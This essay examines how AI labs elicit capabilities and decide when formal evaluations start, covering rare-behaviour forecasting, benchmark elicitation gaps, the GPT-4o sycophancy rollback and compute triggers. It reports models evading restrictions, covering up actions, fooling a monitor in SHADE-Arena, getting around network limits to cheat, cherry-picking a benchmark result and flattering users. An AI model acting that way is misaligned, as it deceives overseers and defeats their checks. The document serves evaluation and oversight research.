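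Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict rare failures from small samples. They asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query, rather than just noting whether one appeared. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. Using 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method needs either direct access to the model's probabilities or many repeated samples. A person typing into a chat window has neither, and will usually see only that no harmful answer appeared.

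### Rare behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses software to scan its staff's use of the model, and has published upper limits on how often it found certain kinds of misbehaviour. Attempts to get around a restriction, such as searching for login details the model hadn't been given, appeared in less than 0.01% of individual responses. Clearly dishonest acts and cases where the model put confidential material on publicly accessible web pages each appeared in less than 0.0002%. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Earlier versions of the model accounted for most of these cases, including all the clear cover-ups.

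If the true rates were at these ceilings, a person who read 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of seeing an attempt to get around a restriction and a 0.1% chance of seeing a clearly dishonest act. If 1,000 staff at a company each received 100 completions a day, there could be ten attempts to get around restrictions every day, but any one person would come across one only about every 100 days and might not notice it.

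Anthropic's 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later, monitored use. Anthropic says this is partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need a large number of transcripts to find them.

These figures describe the model's propensity in the mix of work that Anthropic's staff happened to give it, and they are almost no evidence about its capability. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and it succeeded about 4–5% of the time, a far higher rate than one in a million. The two rates measure different things, but they show why a tester who wants to know whether a model can do something should ask it to do it rather than wait for it to happen.

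Testers can't measure a model's propensity for a behaviour by asking for it, but they can recreate the circumstances in which it tends to occur. Attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed, or when a bug or an outage blocked its work. Suppose an outage blocks one task in 1,000, and the model then misbehaves one time in ten. The overall rate is 0.01%, but a tester who causes the outage deliberately needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

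The ceilings also depend on how well the monitoring software works, since any cases it misses aren't counted. Anthropic adds that cover-ups may be more frequent in other kinds of use.

### How far better elicitation moves a result

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does for a casual tester and what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out. The size of the gap varies greatly between tasks.

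McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured one part of it. They let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, work for much longer than usual on five benchmarks. They measured length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

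| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
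| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

A larger budget added almost nothing where the usual budget was already in the many millions. HealthBench scores also barely changed, even though the usual budget there is tiny. The FrontierMath figures are less certain because they come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but the scoring generously counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in attempts without feedback, the models solved fewer tasks on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from repeated submissions was 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right. This again makes a model look much more capable when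 used by someone who can check its work.

The same researchers also analysed hacking tests of ten models, all of which were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so a tester would learn very little about what they could do from a short chat. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the newer ones continued to improve. A tester who gives each new checkpoint the same short task may therefore underrate the newest one the most.

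Time limits and tools also affect scores. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench under the standard rules, and 92.1% after Anthropic adopted fixes to some faulty tasks and extended the time limit to four hours. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to find buttons and menus in screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% without programming tools and 83.1% with them. The newer and generally stronger Mythos Preview scored 79.5% without tools, below Opus 4.6's score with them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR found differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions on certain tasks that models carry out on a computer.

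Several small shortcomings in a test can together make a model look much less capable than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine separate aspects of a set-up, each of which lets the model reach 95% of its potential. If the effects multiply, the model reaches only 63% of its potential (0.95⁹). In practice, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, so this is only an illustration. But outsiders often can't tell how good the set-up was. Of the published papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

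Better elicitation need not be expensive. Wei and colleagues took an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, gave it a standard set of hacking tools and tested it on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. They tried five improvements:

- more attempts at each puzzle
- more steps within an attempt
- prompts that the model rewrote after failing
- training on the model's own successful solutions
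- a workflow that the model redesigned for itself

They could raise the success rate by more than 40% relative to the original agent with eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip, without help from a person or a stronger model.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can be used to measure the benefit of repeated attempts. If c out of N recorded attempts succeeded, pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 2 of 12 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 17% and pass@5 is 68%. The gain from each extra attempt shrinks as k grows.

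A failure that persists despite extensive efforts to overcome it is far stronger evidence of inability than a failure in a chat window. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Some biology scores rose dramatically, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of written questions, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. But the retrained version remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on examples made for that purpose. Taking a majority vote among many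 answers did not improve its results in biology, and training on worked examples and adding better software around the model improved its hacking very little.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A failure on this week's checkpoint would be more reassuring if abilities always grew gradually, because testers could expect to see a weak version first. Researchers argued for several years about whether abilities do grow this way. In 2022, Jason Wei and others described "emergent" abilities, which were absent from small models and appeared abruptly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might only appear because of how the models were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this exchange.

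Scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

This explanation is right in some cases and wrong in others. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and within single training runs. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, in most cases, performance on a particular task follows no predictable trend. A training team therefore can't assume that a specific ability, such as hacking, will improve smoothly because overall training progress is smooth.

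Chance seems to be part of the reason. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, reset part of it to random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models never learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, some learned it and the rest scored close to zero. Above 20%, they all learned it. More exam questions made a model more likely to learn the format, but each model tended either to learn it or not. The two groups remained visible when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone could not explain them.

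In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small models in five sizes, with ten training runs per size and 154 saved checkpoints per run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, though usually earlier in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task.

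The jumps in performance coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects a model's prediction of the next one. Baherwani and colleagues inserted up to 16 attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed for the task even though it had failed the test.

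The largest of these models had 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the tasks were very simple. Complicated abilities such as hacking probably depend on many skills that models learn at different times, which could make improvement more gradual. But nobody has shown that improvement is always gradual, so testers who find nothing in one checkpoint still need to test the next.

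## Turning an impression into a recorded finding

In the hypothetical training run described earlier, an engineer gets the week 14 checkpoint to write a working attack and tells two colleagues. At that point the company has little more than a rumour. The result becomes a finding when somebody else can repeat it, an expert has judged its importance, and a named person has to decide what to do about it by a set date.

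### From a surprising chat to a decision

The engineer should first try to reproduce the result in fresh sessions with the same checkpoint and prompt, choosing the number of attempts beforehand and counting the failures. Without a fixed number, the engineer may be tempted to continue until a good result appears. Claude Mythos Preview did this when Anthropic staff asked it to speed up a program. After the real work was over, it ran about 160 more experiments on identical code. It then recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a typical time of about 7.58.

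The next step is to log the checkpoint, the full prompt and the settings, which are easy to forget but can greatly change the result. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software around the model, and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold gain with 40 hours, so the same model fell just short of the eight-hour mark with the standard software and passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental version. Anthropic also had to rerun tests after finding a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens when they could handle a million.

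Then a domain expert should look at the output. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In biology, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

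Finally, the report needs an owner and a deadline. The engineer has other work to do, and the two colleagues may each assume that somebody else is dealing with it. A date matters because the training team may replace the checkpoint within days, after which people can easily dismiss the result as out of date. A complete record for the invented case might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
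| Checkpoint | Week 14, third save, helpful-only version |
| Prompt | Full text, with a copy of the program under attack |
| Settings | Command-line tools, reasoning on, up to 1 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | 3 working attacks in 20 fresh sessions |
| Memorisation check | No matching attack online; 2 successes in 20 after changes to the program |
| Expert's view | A professional would need about two days |
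| Owner | Head of the hacking evaluations |
| Decision due | Friday: start the formal evaluation early, restrict access, or close the report with a written reason |

### What company procedures require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures that cover parts of this process, mainly formal assessment. At Anthropic, subject experts document their findings on a model's capabilities, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. But this assessment starts with capability evaluations, so it may never include an engineer's surprising chat with the model.

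OpenAI's procedure for safety incidents comes closer to the full sequence. Employees can escalate a possible incident, and OpenAI then uses a written plan to decide whether it qualifies as one, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact. But the only deadlines in the published description are for reporting to authorities.

OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This gives engineers another way to get an informal result on record. If the reasoning assumes that a model can't attack real software, an engineer who has watched it do so has found one of those conditions, but would have to know about the assumption to recognize it.

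Under these procedures, the other steps are good practice for an informal result but not required. They are repeating the result, recording the prompt and settings, and setting a date for an internal decision.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give an impression that conflicted with its measurements of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

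OpenAI tested the update in several ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Internal experts also spent a lot of time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, and looked at their ratings and how they used it.

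The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process did not test for it.

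OpenAI finished the rollout, which it later called "the wrong call", on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The measurements were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test also relied partly on such ratings. The test that outweighed the experts was therefore partly measuring something that training had just increased. The experts' unease did not come from those ratings, so it was more informative than another favourable score from users.

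An impression that a model is "slightly off" is hard to act on because nobody can reproduce it or count how often it happens. If a tester had saved ten conversations in which the new version endorsed a bad plan, and had given the same prompts to the old version, OpenAI would have had a small measurement to weigh against the A/B test results.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, pointing out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". Willison is right about this launch, but it is harder to draw a general rule from it. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates had also felt slightly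 off to someone and then caused no trouble. If many had, another vague complaint was a poor reason to stop a launch.

OpenAI committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals indicate behaviour problems, even if the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an opt-in early trial to collect user feedback. It did not specify how many testers must object to block a launch, or what evidence they must provide.

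This was a release candidate with a behavioural fault. The case is therefore relevant to how much weight impressions deserve when measurements are favourable, but it has little bearing on how to detect a dangerous capability during training.

### Staff reports and the AI research threshold

Anthropic already gives staff impressions official weight. One of its thresholds covers models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to use automated research tasks to rule this out, because a model that failed them was clearly not close to the threshold. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use them for this.

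According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months' work on the software around it. For the previous model, the numbers had dropped after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would have happened for Mythos Preview, but it didn't hold that discussion. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result if the company questions only the people who gave high answers.

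In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

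Anthropic based the determination mainly on its everyday use of the model, rather than on either survey. The model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that it was difficult to explain the basis for the judgement in a way others could check, and said it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

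One measurement did suggest that AI might be speeding up progress. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, and around Mythos Preview the index began to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the improvements it could identify, and they confirmed that AI had not helped significantly. Anthropic considered these interviews its most direct evidence that AI had not caused the faster rise. It could not publish the details, but gave external reviewers more information. Staff reassurance helped Anthropic discount a worrying score, whereas OpenAI had given favourable scores more weight than staff doubts.

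The way Anthropic collected its examples may also have made the model look weaker. To illustrate the model's limits, the company searched internal reports of problems with Claude, which naturally contain failures. It then checked claims of major successes for exaggeration, and acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. A fairer check would also look for unreported successes and for cases where staff underrated the model's contribution.

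Later system cards still rely heavily on staff experience. For Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic reported no new staff survey in its discussion of this threshold, and again called its own daily use the most significant factor. It also reported results from CoBench, a newer test in which a model gets a past state of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggested that the test might be misleading on this point, because staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. The difference did not affect the determination, because both models scored below 85%, the minimum Anthropic expects from a model that could replace its researchers.

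METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and found it weaker on tasks that needed judgement and open-ended reasoning, which matched what an Anthropic researcher had told METR in an interview. However, METR suspected that staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview was too high. If so, people can misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day, which makes a determination based on daily use less reliable than it may seem.

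Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still "far from substituting" for its research staff. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported that, in testing before release, the new models had helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These capabilities are impressive, but their relevance to the research threshold depends on how much of the work people did. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's reading of the threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card that discusses the subject under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for this risk.

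A survey would be more useful if the company asked the same people the same questions about every model, before they saw the test results, and published the answers. Changes in the answers from one model to the next would then be informative even if everyone exaggerated.

### Choosing which checkpoint to test

Staff knowledge also affects which version of a model the experts test. Anthropic relied partly on "internal knowledge" when it picked a checkpoint of Mythos Preview for the expert trials. It also compared that checkpoint's automated scores with those of the released model, and concluded that the two were similar in the capabilities relevant to the risks.

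That comparison is sensible, but it is less informative when scores are close to the maximum. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 out of 1 on one long virology task, which leaves little room to see whether a later checkpoint is better. The internal knowledge might fill that gap. If three biologists had noticed that a newer checkpoint gave better laboratory advice, that would be a good reason to test it. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone noticed this, because Anthropic does not say what the knowledge consisted of.

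The choice of checkpoint can affect the result. For Mythos 5.1, experts used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic called it representative, but suspected that some weaknesses were more pronounced in it than in the released model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. Such a difference would make the released model look safer than it is.

The Mythos 5.1 card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. Its summary of the risk findings says Anthropic ran all the evaluations on the final checkpoint, but the detailed account says the expert trials and several automated scores came from the earlier one. A company could avoid such confusion by recording the checkpoint used in each test, why it was chosen, who recommended it, and any known differences from the final model.

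### Whether compulsory logging would put testers off

A plausible objection to this record-keeping is that it would discourage exploration, though this is a guess about how people would behave. Sébastien Bubeck asked for his unicorn on a whim, and might not have bothered if he had needed to fill in a form first. Staff might also avoid strange or alarming prompts if they thought a manager would read them. That would be a serious loss, because strange prompts sometimes reveal abilities that no planned test covers.

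The software that runs a checkpoint can automatically save the checkpoint's version, the prompt, the settings and the output, which spares the tester the paperwork. Companies already do much of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of internal use and of training and evaluations. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used software to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and flag surprising behaviour, and researchers then reviewed the summaries. The system detected that the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it cheat on a task. The model succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes.

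Stored prompts can also be rerun on later models. In the 24-hour review before Mythos Preview's internal release, Anthropic replayed a week of real coding prompts from its staff on the new model. A company could also keep every prompt that once produced a surprise and rerun them all on each new checkpoint it saves.

Automatic logging does less to reduce the fear of being watched, and may even increase it if people know that the system saves everything. A company can reduce this fear by limiting who may read the logs and promising not to use them to judge employees. Legal protection for staff who report concerns may also help. Automatic logging can also miss some tests, because researchers who load a checkpoint with their own code may bypass the logging system.

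The best arrangement is probably to log every session automatically and ask testers only to press a button and write a sentence when something surprises them. The owner and the domain expert would do the rest, and only for flagged sessions. If 200 people each flag one session a month, that makes about ten reports per working day. Most would take only a few minutes, and a company that spends hundreds of hours of expert time on a formal evaluation can spare that time.

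## Deciding when formal evaluation must start

In the invented example, the week 14 attack did not set off a trigger, so the head of the hacking evaluations could decide whether to start the formal evaluation early. The company's only trigger was an amount of effective compute, which the run reached in week 16 regardless of what the engineer had found. With a different trigger, the evaluation might have started earlier or much later.

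### Five kinds of trigger

Company frameworks have used five main kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | It has grown by a set multiple since the last full evaluation | It can fire in the middle of a training run | Somebody has to estimate how much algorithms have improved |
| Elapsed time | A set number of months has passed | Anyone can check a date | A model can improve a great deal in between |
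| Screening score | A cheap automated test reaches a preset mark | It responds to what the model can do | It covers only abilities that somebody has written a test for |
| Planned deployment | The company prepares to release the model | It is hard to overlook | Staff may already have used the model for weeks |
| Judgement | Designated people conclude that the model is "significantly more capable" | They can consider any evidence | Outsiders can't tell when they should have reached that conclusion |

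Testing on a fixed schedule can miss rapid gains in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A company that tested every six months could have missed the whole increase. OpenAI responded by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High threshold. Under that approach, every new model warrants a full evaluation, but the company must still decide which checkpoint to evaluate.

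A screening test also needs a schedule. If software runs it on every saved checkpoint, the company will learn of a high score within days. If the team runs it only before a release, it works as a deployment trigger, because a high score can't start a formal evaluation any earlier.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year under the policy and found that the company had completed its latest round of evaluations three days late. It said the extra time had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay hardly matters, but this one shows how a strict deadline can produce a worse test.

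From October 2024, Anthropic gave a model a quick preliminary assessment, followed by a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to get one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the relevant areas, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Anthropic kept these rules in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and also promised to reduce interim risk promptly if a model needed safeguards that were not ready.

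Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from July, no longer sets a compute multiple for starting an evaluation. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
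- It determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through serious misalignment or the automation of research. It then has 30 days to publish.

These rules set deadlines for publishing an analysis. They require evaluation only indirectly, because an analysis needs evidence. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so if an engineer notices something in week 14 and the company doesn't agree until week 20, the 30 days start in week 20. The second rule doesn't mention biological weapons or hacking, and the engineer's working attack would not start the 30 days by itself.

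The policy is more concrete about one kind of internal use, requiring the next Risk Report to cover any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic explains the general lack of detail by saying that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a reasonable argument against a fixed list of tests, but Anthropic could still set a date or event for starting them.

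OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The 2025 version dropped the doubling rule and focused on planned deployments and large jumps in capability. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including during development. Its firmer commitment combines a deployment trigger with a screening trigger. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on the model, having decided in advance what scores would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. It also considers evidence from experts.

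In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with regular evaluation of the company's most powerful models, plus any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It also described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold designed to be crossed before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

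All three companies therefore started with numerical triggers and later relied more on deployment dates and judgement. An outsider who knows the training figures can check whether a company kept to a numerical trigger, even a badly chosen one. It is much harder to show that a company should have called a model "significantly more capable" three weeks sooner.

None of these frameworks explicitly requires a formal evaluation after an informal finding. Anthropic's older policy came closest, because the Responsible Scaling Officer could act on anything, including a colleague's saved chat. OpenAI draws on "internal research and signals" to decide whether a capability could cause severe harm. A staff discovery could count as a signal, but the framework does not require an evaluation in response. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a way to inquire informally about possible violations of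 its policy, but a surprising ability in a model is not a violation.

Informal findings do lead to evaluations. For example, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures that limited internal use exposed in its long-running model. A written rule could make this response more dependable by requiring the company to run the relevant screening tests within two working days after someone reproduces a success on a task close to a threshold. A false alarm would then take up a little computing time rather than months of expert work.

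### How often a compute trigger fires

If computation stays fixed and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of gᵗ after t years. A trigger set at a multiple m fires when gᵗ = m, so:

t = ln m ÷ ln g

Suppose a company uses the same amount of raw computation to train every model, but its algorithms become six times more efficient each year. If formal evaluation must start after a fourfold increase in effective computation (raw computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), it will be due after ln 4 ÷ ln 6 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. A rule that counts only raw computation would never require an evaluation, because that amount stays the same.

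*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, if algorithms also improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the trigger is met much more often.

| Multiple | Framework that used it | Fixed computation | Computation growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI, 2023 | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
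| 4 | Anthropic, 2023 | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 6 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 12 months | 6.8 months |

At that rate of growth in computation, even a trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw computation would require a formal evaluation once a year. Raw computation is also practical because a company doesn't have to measure it again after every round of fine-tuning. It was a reasonable guide as long as developers improved their models largely by using more computation.

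An effective-compute trigger depends on a good estimate of algorithmic progress. If a company believes algorithms improve threefold a year, it will expect a fourfold increase to take about 15 months. If the true rate is sixfold, effective compute will have risen nearly tenfold by then. The company could start the evaluation half a year late without knowing it.

The rate of progress may also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures for 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures come from text in OpenAI's own codebase and do not directly measure algorithmic efficiency. But they are a good reason not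 to assume, as the nine-month example does, that last year's rate of progress will continue.

#### Kaplan's statement about Claude

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an example of the problem with raw computation in December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance benchmarks, and that Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that many of the models used "considerably less" and that the figure includes post-training.

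Most of these models would not have reached a trigger fixed at 10²⁶ operations, a figure that has also appeared in legal rules. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train each new model. After a year of sixfold algorithmic progress, its latest model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match using the old methods. The model's effective compute is therefore above the threshold, although its raw compute is still only half the threshold.

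Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, pointed out that because the statement covers only "most" models, Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest, may have used more. A trigger at 10²⁶ might therefore still cover the models of greatest concern. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that this threshold could miss some highly capable models and said the company now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover more models now, but continued algorithmic progress would eventually make the new threshold too high as well.

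#### Pretraining loss as a trigger

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to compare models from different developers and set shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting transformative capabilities when loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and to set limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

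Pretraining loss could make a good trigger for a formal evaluation. A training team can measure it before there is an assistant to test, and a fall in loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Using it also wouldn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next.

Relying on pretraining loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, though. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that second stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested some of these models under different conditions, so small differences in score may not mean much. Even so, a company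 that relied on loss alone could have skipped a full evaluation of o3 because GPT-4.5 had already passed one.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict and their loss per token looks better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would largely solve this, but the companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. These relate more directly to safety, but most come later in training than a loss measurement.

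### Testing early or testing the final model

A trigger can start an evaluation of an early checkpoint or of the model the company plans to release. Early testing leaves time to act on the results, but it needs a safety buffer because the model will keep improving. Testing the final model evaluates the version people will use, but leaves little time to act on the results.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set the buffer at six times effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between evaluations, so that training could continue safely during testing. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and computation stays fixed, the model uses up the buffer in 12 months. In the worst case, it falls just short of triggering a warning in one evaluation, and the next begins 9.3 months later. That leaves 2.7 months to finish the evaluation, decide what the results mean and install safeguards.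 If computation also grows fourfold a year, that time shrinks to about 1.5 months.

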